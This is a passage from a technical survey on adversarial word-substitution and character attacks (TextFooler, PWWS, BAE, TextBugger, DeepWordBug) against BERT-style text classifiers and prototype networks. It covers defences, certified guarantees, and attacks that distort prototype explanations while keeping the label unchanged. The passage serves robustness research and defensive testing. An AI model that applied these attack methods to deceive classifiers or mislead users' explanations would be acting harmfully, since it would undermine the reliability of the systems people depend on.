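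If each of the nine words has five substitutes, the review has about ten million ($6^9$) possible versions, and the attack tries at most 45 of them. An untried version may therefore still flip the label when the attack fails. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding the smallest successful edit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every text.

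Successful edits are also rare. Yang and colleagues could fool BERT on at least 89.7 percent of IMDB film reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90 percent of the reviews, over nine in ten random substitutions left the prediction correct. Sourati and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 paraphrased their test texts, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, with or without prototypes. Attacks measure the worst case, so their results are a poor guide to how a network handles ordinary rewording.

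### Five attacks

Sourati and colleagues used five established attacks, which differ in how they choose a target and what they do to it.

| Attack | Choice of target | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with the most influence on the prediction | Replaces the word with a close synonym that fits the grammar |
| PWWS | Words that are influential and also have an effective synonym | Replaces the word with that synonym |
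| BAE | Influential words | Hides part of the text and lets BERT suggest words to replace or insert |
| TextBugger | Important sentences, then words within them | Inserts spaces, deletes or swaps characters, or substitutes similar characters or words |
| DeepWordBug | Words with a high importance score | Makes small character changes |

BAE suggests words that fit the context but may change the meaning. In "The soup was ___", "awful" fits as well as "excellent". A character edit can turn "great" into "gr eat", which people read easily but an encoder splits into different tokens. A flipped label may then reflect the spelling more than what the network has learned.

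A shortcut can make a network look robust. The planted token "#1" has no synonyms, so TextFooler and PWWS can't replace it. If the token determines the predicted label of a review, changing the other words won't change the prediction, and the attack success rate will be close to zero. DeepWordBug could flip the label by turning "#1" into "1#". A tester should therefore use at least one character attack, and shouldn't take a low success rate as a sign that the network relies on the right features.

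### Direct attacks and collected edits

A targeted attack runs on the tested network and adapts to its weaknesses. A static attack takes less computation. Researchers attack other classifiers, collect the edits that fooled them, and measure the tested network's accuracy on the edited texts. Sourati and colleagues, who use these terms, ran both kinds of attack in the main study of text prototype networks under attack.

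They used IMDB reviews with two classes, AG-News articles with four, and short DBPedia descriptions of Wikipedia subjects with nine. They built two versions of each model, one with a prototype layer and one with an ordinary classification layer, on each of three pretrained encoders, BART, BERT and Electra. In both versions, they trained only the last layer of the encoder. The two versions' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on unedited texts from all three datasets.

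For the direct attacks, they aimed for 800 successful edits per attack. For the collected edits, they attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT until they had 800 successes on each, then kept only the texts on which the attack had succeeded against all three models. For BAE on DBPedia, this left 347 texts with three edited versions each, 1,041 in total. Because they had used the standard BERT to produce these edits, they tested a smaller version of BERT.

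Collected edits were a much easier test than direct attacks. TextFooler fooled the ordinary BERT classifier on 99.9 percent of IMDB reviews when attacking it directly, but the classifier got 85.9 percent of the collected TextFooler edits right.

### How much prototypes helped

The table shows the percentage of direct TextFooler attacks that succeeded. "Best settings" are the most robust ones, and the last column averages over all the settings that Sourati and colleagues tried.

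| Dataset | Encoder | No prototypes | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BART | 100.0 | 73.1 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | BERT | 99.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| IMDB | Electra | 99.3 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| AG-News | BART | 76.5 | 62.2 | 76.2 |
| AG-News | BERT | 88.8 | 70.5 | 82.1 |
| AG-News | Electra | 87.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| DBPedia | BART | 71.9 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| DBPedia | BERT | 61.3 | 41.0 | 51.3 |
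| DBPedia | Electra | 75.3 | 35.6 | 46.5 |

Prototypes lowered the attack success rate by an average of 23 points across the nine rows with the best settings, and by 12 with average settings. TextFooler still succeeded on most IMDB and AG-News texts.

The best settings were among 270 combinations that Sourati and colleagues tried for each encoder, covering two distance measures, five numbers of prototypes and three strengths for each of three loss terms. They mention no separate set of attacks for choosing among them. Chance alone can't explain the result, because if all 270 networks had a true success rate of 50 percent and each measurement used 1,600 texts, the lowest measurement would typically be only three or four points too low. But someone who builds a single network without attacking hundreds of alternatives should expect results closer to the average column.

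Averaged across settings, direct attacks still succeeded less often with prototypes in 44 of the 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack, and equally often in the other. Prototypes were less reliable at making attackers change more words. With the best settings, successful attacks on prototype networks changed a larger share of the words in 71.0 percent of the conditions, but this fell to 31.0 percent when results were averaged across settings. For BERT on IMDB, successful TextFooler attacks changed 5.0 percent of the words without prototypes, 15.4 percent with the best prototype settings and 7.1 percent on average across settings.

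Results are worse on the collected TextFooler edits. This table shows accuracy on those edits, so higher is better. The last column is for ordinary classifiers with adversarial training, which adds edited texts with their correct labels to the training data.

| Dataset | Encoder | No prototypes | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BART | 87.6 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 96.5 |
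| IMDB | BERT | 85.9 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| IMDB | Electra | 95.6 | 96.3 | 86.8 | 95.8 |
| AG-News | BART | 85.8 | 88.8 | 79.6 | 90.1 |
| AG-News | BERT | 80.7 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| AG-News | Electra | 77.8 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| DBPedia | BART | 71.3 | 74.8 | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| DBPedia | BERT | 82.0 | 85.8 | 79.4 | 91.0 |
| DBPedia | Electra | 84.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 92.8 |

Across all attacks, prototype networks with the best settings beat the plain model in 93.7 percent of the conditions. When their results were averaged over all settings, they beat it in only 31.2 percent, and never on IMDB.

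Adversarial training beat even the best prototype settings in 71.2 percent of the conditions, including every attack on DBPedia. The main exception was Electra on AG-News, where prototypes did better against all five attacks. Sourati and colleagues rightly stress that prototypes need no extra data. Adversarial training may also depend on training on the right kind of edit. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary classifier on DeepWordBug edits. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1 to 37.4 percent, but under TextFooler only from 17.8 to 22.4 percent. The two defences could be combined, but Sourati and colleagues report no network that does this.

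They also compared their networks with two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and a prototype network did better in every condition. This is weak evidence that the prototype networks are more robust, because GPT-4o was already less accurate before any edits. It classified only 71.4 percent of the unedited AG-News articles correctly, compared with about 93 percent for the prototype networks, which had trained on the task.

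### Do distances to prototypes resist noise?

Two settings clearly affected robustness. Networks with only two prototypes were easier to fool than those with four or more, but going beyond four made little difference. Strong clustering, which pulls training texts tightly around their nearest prototypes, also made the networks easier to fool. The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance had no clear effect, and neither did the loss terms that keep prototypes close to training texts and away from one another.

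Sourati and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers are fragile because they separate the classes with flat boundaries, which noise can easily push a text across. Prototype networks, they argue, compare a text with prototypes that act as class centres. But comparing distances can produce a flat boundary too. If a network simply picks the nearer of two prototypes, the label depends on the sign of

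$$\lVert e-p_1\rVert^2-\lVert e-p_2\rVert^2 \;=\; 2\,e\cdot(p_2-p_1)+\lVert p_1\rVert^2-\lVert p_2\rVert^2 .$$

The squared length of $e$ cancels out, leaving a linear function of the embedding, as in an ordinary classifier. Extra prototypes or unequal weights can make the boundary curved, which is consistent with the poor results from using two prototypes.

The clustering result is harder to reconcile with the explanation that closeness to class centres protects a text, because pulling texts closer to those centres reduced robustness. Sourati and colleagues think strong clustering leaves too little variety in the embedding space. The distances they give as evidence are hard to interpret because they have been transformed, and their spread is about nine times wider with strong clustering, whereas less variety would suggest a narrower spread.

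Raina and colleagues offer a rival explanation for robustness of this kind, though they didn't test prototype networks. A black-box attack relies on small changes in the output probabilities to tell which words matter. If the probabilities hardly move, the attack searches blindly. They produced this effect on purpose by dividing the class scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

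$$P(c \mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(z_{c'}/T)} .$$

Dividing all scores by the same positive number $T$ never changes which class wins, but it can hide the effect of deleting a word. If the gap between two scores is 1.2 and deleting "great" halves it, the probability drops from 77 to 65 percent at $T=1$. At $T=0.01$, the gap falls from 120 to 60, and a computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 both times, so "great" appears as unimportant as "the".

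On short film reviews, a low temperature raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8 to 54.4 percent without changing the classifier's predictions. The attack's success rate fell from 80 to 39 percent, a slightly larger improvement than the best result from prototypes in the first table. When Raina and colleagues reset the temperature to give realistic probabilities, searched for edits on that version and tried them on the original, accuracy returned to 17.8 percent.

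A prototype layer could have a similar effect because it changes the size of the class scores. This would explain why prototypes helped consistently in direct attacks, which use the tested network's probabilities to choose edits, but not on collected edits, which were fixed in advance.

The same pattern could have a more mundane explanation. The attack success rate counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the edit, while accuracy on collected edits counts all texts. Some of the 270 combinations, such as two prototypes for nine classes, may classify badly even without edits, which would lower the average accuracy on collected edits without necessarily raising the attack success rate. Reporting each network's accuracy on unedited texts would be an easy test of this explanation, and resetting the temperature before each attack would be an easy test of the other one.

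There seems to be no well-known replication on text from 2025 or 2026 that does either. The closest recent experiment used images. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) trained an encoder, froze it and compared different final layers on top. Under a simple one-step attack, a nearest-prototype layer was more robust than the two linear layers on all three datasets. Only the final layer differed between the networks, so this result supports Sourati and colleagues. But under a stronger attack on handwritten digits, accuracy fell to near zero for all the networks with ordinary encoders, with or without prototypes.

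### Edits that change the meaning

A changed prediction is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. In one of Sourati and colleagues' examples, TextFooler edits a description of Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century saint from North Wales. "Saint" becomes "St" in the name and "street" later in the text, and the prediction changes from a category that includes people to "Place". The edited text describes a street in North Wales, so counting this as a failure of the network seems harsh, though the text still mentions a patron saint.

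Sourati and colleagues checked whether the edits preserved meaning by comparing the texts before and after with a separate embedding model, and found an average similarity of 0.97. This is weak evidence for long texts, because changing one word in a 200-word review will barely move its embedding, even if the word is "not". The check also relies on the kind of model whose similarity scores are in question.

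Their best evidence on this point comes from AdvGLUE, a published benchmark of human-reviewed edits. On its 148 edited film-review sentences, the prototype networks were more accurate than the plain models with all three encoders, even averaged over all settings: 37.6 against 29.8 percent for BART, 47.1 against 42.0 for BERT, and 56.4 against 44.3 for Electra. With so few sentences, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Still, the agreement between encoders is encouraging and weakens the idea that prototypes help only by confusing the attacker's search.

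Edits that change a text's meaning can also distort the comparison between networks. TextFooler had to change three times as many words in IMDB reviews to fool the best BERT prototype network as to fool plain BERT, so it probably changed the meaning more often. Suppose people judged that the correct label had changed in 5 percent of the successful edits against plain BERT and 20 percent of those against the prototype network. If those edits no longer counted as successes, the success rate would fall from 99.9 to 94.9 percent for plain BERT and from 79.8 to 63.8 percent for the prototype network, and the prototype network's advantage would grow from 20 to 31 points.

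A tester can measure this by asking people to label a sample of edited texts without showing them the originals or the predictions. The sample should include successful edits from every network, since an error rate measured on one network may not apply to another.

### Guarantees against every edit

Attacks can show that a network is fragile but not that it is safe. For safety, a tester needs a proof that covers every edit of a certain kind. Saralajew and colleagues proved such a guarantee, published in 2025, for a prototype classifier whose similarities fall off exponentially with distance:

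$$s_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e-p_j\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

Networks with similarities of this form are called RBF networks. The simplest case uses the same $\sigma$ for every prototype and no evidence from absent features. If an edit moves the embedding by $\delta$, each distance changes by at most $\delta$, so each similarity is multiplied by a factor between $e^{-\delta/\sigma}$ and $e^{\delta/\sigma}$. The class scores are sums of similarities with non-negative weights, so the same limits apply to them. In the worst case, the correct class loses by the lower factor and its closest rival gains by the upper one. The label therefore can't flip as long as

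$$\delta < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{z_y}{z_{c'}} ,$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{c'}$ that of the rival. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and scores of 0.60 and 0.15, the limit is 0.35.

Training can maximize this limit directly, which raised the share of guaranteed labels for the digit classifier mentioned earlier from 0.2 to 15.2 percent. An older type of classifier that simply picks the nearest prototype reached 32.3 percent but was less accurate on unaltered digits.

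None of these classifiers had an encoder. If one is added, this proof, like the earlier bound, covers only changes to the embedding. Saralajew and colleagues also could not reliably train exponential similarities on top of a deep encoder, and every current text prototype network has one.

Khan and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz constant $K$ for the encoder would extend a guarantee about embeddings to the input. If no embedding shift up to $\varepsilon$ changes the label, then no input change up to $\varepsilon/K$ does either. The theorem holds for any measure of distance, including the number of words changed.

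Obtaining a reliable $K$ is the difficult part. Khan and colleagues add small random noise to each training image and penalize the encoder if the embedding moves too far. Combined with prototypes, this kept accuracy on digits at 52.9 percent under the strong attack that reduced the accuracy of networks with other encoders to almost zero. But on CIFAR-10 photographs, 95 percent of the sampled pairs still violated the intended limit, so they describe their results as measured robustness, not a guarantee. For text, a tester would have to replace the random noise with word substitutions, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount the way a pixel can.

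Another kind of guarantee avoids the encoder altogether. In *SAFER* (2020), Ye, Gong and Liu replace a single prediction with a vote. They make many copies of a text, swap words in each copy for random related words, and choose the label that most copies receive. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the related words of the two largely overlap, so most of the possible copies stay the same. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between word $i$ and any of its listed synonyms, as a share from 0 to 1. The vote share of any label can then change by at most

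$$q = 1-\prod_i q_i ,$$

and the label is safe if its lead over the runner-up exceeds $2q$. Suppose three words in a review have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. Then $q$ is 0.16, and a vote of 80 to 20 percent is safe because its lead of 60 points is well above the required 32.

With BERT, Ye and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 87.35 percent of IMDB reviews, even if an attacker replaced every word with a listed synonym. Ordinary BERT got 20.1 percent right under the TextFooler attack. The guarantee doesn't cover spelling changes or words outside the list. It was also much weaker on Amazon reviews, where a simpler network reached 24.92 percent.

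The method needs only a classifier's outputs, so it should also work with text prototype networks. But it would complicate the explanation, because each copy has its own similarity vector and the prototypes displayed for the original text may not be the ones that determined the vote. A display could instead show each prototype's average contribution over all copies.

For short texts, a tester can try every small edit. A review of 20 words with five synonyms each has 100 versions with one replacement and 4,750 with two. If none of these 4,850 versions flips the label, no attack that replaces up to two words with listed synonyms can succeed. Three replacements add 142,500 versions, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. For such cases, Yang and colleagues suggest testing a random sample. With 738 versions, the tester can estimate what share keep the correct label, to within 5 percentage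 points at 95 percent confidence. The sample is likely to miss the rare edit that an attacker is looking for.

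## Comparing the prototypes before and after an edit

An attack pairs an original text with an edited version. The network gives each text a label and a list of displayed prototypes. A tester can compare the two lists to see whether the explanation changed when the prediction did. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the label and the prototypes change, and each can be interpreted in at least two ways.

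| | Same prototypes | Different prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | The edit didn't matter, or the display missed a new reason for the same label | The display followed a new reason, or it reacted to an edit that didn't matter |
| Different prediction | The display left out what flipped the label, or the decision was close and barely changed | The display followed what flipped the label, or it only followed the label |

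### Why the decision basis comes first

Suppose someone changes "The soup at the airport was cold" to "The soup at the airport was chilly", and both the label and the prototypes stay the same. This is reassuring if the network relies on the soup's temperature. But if it relies on "airport", the edit left that word unchanged, so the result isn't evidence for or against the prototypes it displays.

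When an edit changes the prototypes but not the prediction, the display may still be correct. Replacing a complaint about cold soup with one about a rude waiter leaves a review negative, but the network should then display prototypes with different complaints. If changing "cold" to "chilly" moves the display from cold food to parking, the display looks faulty, although the network may really have changed the basis for its prediction.

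Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that an edit can change which words a classifier uses without changing its prediction. Their classifier, which has no prototypes, selects 20 percent of the words in a film-review sentence and predicts from those alone, so anyone can see which words it used. They adapted the TextFooler attack to change the selection while keeping the prediction. Even counting synonyms as the same word, they could replace the entire selection for 31.8 percent of the sentences by editing 10 percent of the words, and for 50.5 percent by editing 20 percent. These are worst cases, and the classifier selects only a few words from a short sentence. Still, a faithful explanation would have had to change completely for those sentences.

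If an edit flips the label but the displayed prototypes stay the same, this can be the failure shown in the earlier worked example. But if the score gap only falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the scores behind the two decisions are almost identical, and the same prototypes can correctly describe both.

A tester can distinguish these readings by deleting words from both versions and rerunning the network. The displayed prototypes should stay the same if the label depends on "cold" before the edit and "chilly" after it, since the basis is the same, but they should change if the label depends on "airport" only after the edit.

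### Three pairs from DBPedia

Sourati and colleagues published three such pairs, which use TextFooler edits of Wikipedia descriptions. For each text, they list the two prototypes the final layer relied on most. "Agent" is the DBPedia class that includes people.

| Subject | Edit | Prediction | Prototypes before | Prototypes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diocese in Brazil | "Diocese" becomes "Bishop" and "Episcopal seat" | Stays Place | P1, P14 (both Place) | P1, P14 (both Place) |
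| Inta Ezergailis, a professor | "professor emerita" becomes "poet and scholar" | Stays Agent | P2, P8 (both Agent) | P2, P7 (Agent, Work) |
| Saint Eigrad | "saint" becomes "street" | Agent to Place | P2, P8 (both Agent) | P1, P14 (both Place) |

The text about the diocese keeps its label and both prototypes after the edit. The training texts nearest to P1 describe a US Marine Corps air station in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort. Their only similarity to a diocese is that they are places, so this display would fit almost any place.

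Sourati and colleagues write that the prototypes stayed the same for the professor too, but their table shows P7 replacing P8. The change makes sense because P7 stands for works, and a poet has more to do with literary works than a professor does. The edit also changed the meaning, since "poet" is not a synonym for "professor emerita". The printed texts may be condensed, as the training texts shown for the prototypes are, so they may not show TextFooler's exact edits.

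In the saint example, Sourati and colleagues say that the new prototypes explain the wrong label. These prototypes, an air station and a seaside resort, do show that the network now treats the text as a description of a place. But they don't identify "street" as the cause, so a reader has to find that word by comparing the original and edited texts.

These examples show that three of the four outcomes occur, but not how often. Only one of the edits flipped the label. Even if that flip had been chosen at random, it would be consistent with a network that leaves its display unchanged in up to 95 percent of flips. The attacks produced many more pairs, so the outcomes could have been counted. *MD-ProTector* also includes a test on adversarially edited texts from the RAID benchmark, but its main results give only detection scores, not the prototypes that the edited texts matched.

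### A display that only repeats the label

Sourati and colleagues note that the features their prototypes represented mostly followed the class label of the nearest training texts. The new prototypes for Saint Eigrad may therefore only restate the new label.

A lookup table that printed P2 and P8 for every Agent and P1 and P14 for every Place would exactly reproduce the displays for the diocese and the saint. It would also score perfectly in a before-and-after comparison, because its list would change exactly when the label flipped. Yet the list would give the user no information beyond the label. Only the professor's display differs from the table's output, because it includes P7, which the table would never print.

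The network had 16 prototypes for nine classes, fewer than two per class on average, so the prototypes it showed could reveal little beyond the label. If P1 and P14 are the only Place prototypes, the network must show those two whenever it shows two Place prototypes.

A tester therefore needs a baseline that knows only the label. For each text, a program draws as many prototypes as the display has from the predicted class, at random, and computes the same measures on them. If the class has $n$ prototypes and the display shows $k$, two independent draws share on average

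$$\frac{k}{n}$$

of their prototypes. With five prototypes per class and three displayed, the expected overlap is 60 percent when the label stays the same. After a flip it is zero, so a complete change of prototypes is no better than the baseline.

Besides having a high overlap, the display has to fit the particular text, because the lookup table would also reach 100 percent overlap. To check the fit, the tester can show readers a text with its real display and a random one from the same class, and ask which belongs to the text. If readers choose correctly only half the time, they learn nothing more from the display than from the label.

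A program can run a similar check if the classes have subclasses. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two and trained ordinary classifiers on the merged classes. They then checked whether each test example and its most similar training example came from the same original class. With cosine similarity between last-layer embeddings, they did 64 percent of the time, averaged over image, text and table data. In a separate test without merging, the nearest example had the predicted class 89 percent of the time. Similar examples can thus match the label much more often than the finer content.

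DBPedia suits this test because its nine classes divide into 70 smaller ones, which divide further into 219. A tester could train on the nine classes and check whether the prototypes for an article about a saint are closer to it in subject than the prototypes for a random article in the Agent class. But sixteen prototypes can't cover 70 subclasses. AG-News would be easier, because merging its four topics into two for training would leave enough prototypes for several per original topic.

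### Measuring the change

Suppose a network has six prototypes. P1, P2 and P3 are favourable reviews and P4, P5 and P6 are complaints. An edit flips a review from positive to negative.

| Prototype | Net weight | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| P2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| P3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| P4 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
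| P5 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| P6 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The score gap falls from 1.10 to −0.10. The three nearest prototypes are P1, P2 and P4 before the edit and P4, P2 and P5 after it. P2 and P4 appear both times, so the top-3 overlap is 67 percent.

Rank correlation uses all six prototypes. With $d_j$ for the number of places that prototype $j$ moves in the ranking by similarity, Spearman's version is

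$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} .$$

P1 drops from first to fourth, P4 rises from third to first, P5 rises from fifth to third, and P3 drops one place. The squares of these changes add up to 18, so $\rho$ is 0.49, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

The change in contributions shows which prototypes flipped the label. P1 accounts for half of the total change of 1.20 but isn't in the display after the edit, so a user who sees only the edited review can't tell that the text moved away from P1. The tester can confirm a prototype's role by restoring its similarity to the value it had before the edit. Restoring P1 raises the gap to 0.50 and restoring P5 raises it to 0.20, so either makes the label positive again, but restoring any other single prototype does not. Yordanov and colleagues ran a related test, clamping prototypes in their language model to check whether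 its stability under synonyms and typos depends on them. Their results suggest that it does overall.

The last measure is class agreement, the share of displayed prototypes that belong to the predicted class. It is 67 percent both before the edit, when two of the three prototypes are favourable reviews, and after it, when two of the three are complaints. A prototype usually takes its class from its nearest training text, and that class can be misleading. P7 is classed as Work, but it may have a positive weight for Agent, in which case it would not be a contradiction to display it for the professor.

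Some networks are designed so that the nearest prototype's class usually matches the predicted label. *MD-ProTector* predicts "human" if the text's similarity to its nearest human prototype exceeds its similarity to its nearest machine prototype by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and similarities of 0.62 (human) and 0.60 (machine), it predicts "machine" although the nearest prototype is human. The two disagree only when the human prototype is nearer by no more than the threshold, so high agreement follows from the design and does not count in the network's favor.

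The measured similarity between explanations before and after an edit can depend heavily on the measure used. Burger, Walter and colleagues (*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, 2025) edited a patient's description of heartburn, changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". They compared the words that LIME ranked as most important before and after. The similarity of the two lists ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. The lowest value came from a measure that counts the positions where the lists differ, so one new word near the top can lower the score by shifting every word below it.

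They also searched for edits of tweets that would push the similarity below 50 percent. The search succeeded every time with the position-counting measure, 88 percent of the time with the share of common words, and 7 percent of the time with a version of rank-biased overlap. Rank-biased overlap compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives later comparisons less weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d} .$$

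$A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the first $d$ entries of the two lists, and $p$ sets how quickly the weights fall. In the example with six prototypes, the measure is 0.30 for $p = 0.5$, well below the top-3 overlap, because the first prototype changed. Part of the instability that Burger and colleagues measured comes from LIME itself, which uses random samples and can give different explanations for the same text. A trained prototype network doesn't have this problem because it computes the same similarities each time for the same text.

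Ranks also exaggerate small changes when prototypes are nearly tied. If two prototypes have similarities of 0.80 and 0.79, a trivial edit can swap them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports signs of this in the image network PIP-Net, whose top five prototypes often had nearly equal similarities. In the same study, removing some prototypes from ProtoPNet made the ranks slightly steadier on photographs of birds and cars but didn't make the predicted classes any steadier, so stable ranks don't guarantee stable predictions.

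Prediction and explanation therefore need separate scores. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) combines them into one score for a prototype-based sound classifier. Under the strongest attack, the normally trained network's combined score was only 0.12, although its score for embedding stability was at least 0.71. The combined score alone doesn't show that the problem was mainly in the predictions.

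### Edits to compare with

A changed display is hard to interpret without knowing how often any edit changes the display. For each adversarial edit, the tester should make a random edit that replaces the same number of words with listed synonyms. If the top-3 overlap averages 50 percent after adversarial edits and 55 percent after random ones, most of the change is unrelated to the attack.

The attack supplies a closer comparison. Before it finds a synonym that flips the label, it usually tries others for the same word that don't. If "fine" flips a review's label and "terrific" doesn't, the tester only has to save the "terrific" version to have an edit of the same word that keeps both the label and the meaning. People should check a sample of these edits, because some of the rejected synonyms will be poor ones too.

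A tester who wants to compare types of edit should apply each type to the same words, because the choice of word can also affect the result. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) attacked a method that highlights important words, using 872 film-review sentences and an ordinary classifier. An attack succeeded if the prediction stayed the same and the highlighting changed substantially. Misspellings succeeded for 86.0 percent of the sentences, synonyms for 67.1 percent, different inflections for 39.5 percent and deleting a single word for 7 percent. But Atmakuri and colleagues misspelled the most important word and deleted the least important one, so we can't conclude from these rates that deletion is a gentler edit.

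Some edits should change the prediction, such as inserting "not" before "good" in a restaurant review. If neither the label nor the prototypes change after this edit, their stability under synonym substitution does not count in the model's favor. Yordanov and colleagues test their model with changes of gender, number and negation as well as with harmless noise.

### How many flips are enough

Suppose a tester collects $n$ flips and the display changes every time. If the true share of flips with an unchanged display were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence solves

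$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$.

| Flips, none with an unchanged display | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 0.4% |

If all 100 displays change after a flip, the true rate of unchanged displays could still be as high as about 3 percent. If one display stays the same, that limit rises to 4.7 percent. TextFooler succeeded in 45.5 percent of its attacks on the best BART network on DBPedia, so getting 100 flips at that rate would require attacking about 220 texts.

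Comparing two rates requires a larger sample than estimating one. If the display changes after 60 of 100 adversarial edits and 40 of 100 random ones, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

Each flip should come from a different text, because five edits of one review are not five independent cases. The result also applies only to the attack that produced the flips. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its flips only just cross the decision boundary, and the displayed prototypes are more likely to stay the same in these cases than after a large change. Reporting the score gap for each flip shows readers how many were close to the boundary.

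### Adding and removing a planted cue

Working out the decision basis for each pair is much easier with a planted cue than with natural text. Suppose a network treats "#1" as a sign of a positive review, and a second planted token, "#7", appears equally often in positive and negative training reviews. The tester then edits reviews as follows and records the prediction and the prototypes each time.

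| Original | Edited | Prediction | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold" | "The soup #1 was cold" | Negative to positive | Changes from the cold soup to the cue |
| "The soup was great" | "The soup #1 was awful" | Stays positive | Changes from the praise to the cue |
| "The soup was great" | "The soup #7 was great" | Stays positive | Stays the praise |

Adding "#1" to the complaint flips the label, and removing it restores the original. The prototypes may change only because the label did, so these pairs still need the same comparison with ordinary positive reviews that the cue score uses.

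Replacing the praise in a review with the cue "#1" is a harder test. The label stays positive but the reason for it changes completely, so a display that only repeats the label can't pass. To confirm that the reason changed, the tester should delete "#1" from the edited review and check that the label becomes negative.

Suppose the tester does this with 100 reviews, and the number of displays that include a prototype containing "#1" rises from 20 before the edit to 70 after it. The label can't explain the increase, because it was positive throughout. If adding "#7" raises the number only to 24, a stray token can't explain the rise to 70 either. But if replacing the praise with the cue had also raised the number only to 24, the displays would be failing to reveal the network's reason for its prediction, provided that it has prototypes containing "#1".

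## Attacks aimed at the explanation itself

The attacks described so far search for edits that flip the label, and any change in the displayed prototypes is a side effect. An attack can also target the explanation by changing the displayed prototypes while keeping the label the same, so that a correct decision comes with a misleading reason. Another option is to flip the label without changing the displayed prototypes, which makes the wrong decision look as well supported as the right one did.

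There appears to be no published attack of either kind on a text prototype network. In the closest study, Sourati and colleagues attacked only the predictions. The available evidence comes from image prototype networks and from ordinary text classifiers whose explanations highlight words.

### A 2 that looks like a 0

Zheng and colleagues attacked an image network that recognizes handwritten digits with 15 prototypes. The network compares the whole image with each prototype and computes the class scores from the 15 distances. It therefore resembles a network with whole-text prototypes more closely than later image networks do, since those compare parts of a picture.

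The attack changes the pixels within a fixed limit. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximizes

$$d_{\text{own}}(x') - \lambda\, d_{\text{other}}(x') - \xi\, L(x') ,$$

where $d_{\text{own}}$ is the average distance to the prototypes of the correct digit, $d_{\text{other}}$ is the average distance to all the others, and $L$ is a loss that grows as the network becomes less likely to give the correct label. The factors $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set how much each part counts. A further term discourages large distances overall.

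In one example, the nearest prototype to an image of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the model still labeled the image a 2. A user would see a correct label explained by a picture of the wrong digit.

The same thing happened across the test set. Before the attack, nearly all images were closer on average to the prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other digit. Afterwards, the two distances had almost the same distribution.

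The altered 2 isn't really close to the 0 either. Its distances to the 15 prototypes range from 0.94 to 1.63, compared with 0.23 to 2.34 before, so the attack mostly moved it away from the prototypes it used to resemble. In all five published examples, the nearest prototype was farther away after the attack (0.51 to 0.95) than before (0.14 to 0.47). A display that shows the distance and warns when it is unusually large might catch such cases, at least until an attacker accounts for the warning.

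### Why fixed weights don't help

Earlier work had proposed a test for whether the explanations of such networks are stable. With $w$ for the final weights and $s$ for the values they multiply, here the distances to the prototypes, the test looks for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert w(x') - w(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert s(x') - s(x) \rVert_2}$$

among slightly altered inputs $x'$. A low value counts as stable. Because a prototype network's weights are fixed, the numerator is always zero and the network gets a perfect score.

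Zheng and colleagues point out that this score does not measure whether the distances are stable. In a network whose weights vary, unstable distances even improve the score, because they make the denominator larger.

Changing the display may take a smaller shift in the embedding than changing the label. In the earlier example with six prototypes, the third and fourth nearest have similarities of 0.60 and 0.50. If similarity is 1 minus distance, a shift of 0.05 can make them equal, because it can lower one and raise the other. Flipping the label takes a shift of at least 1.10/8, or about 0.14.

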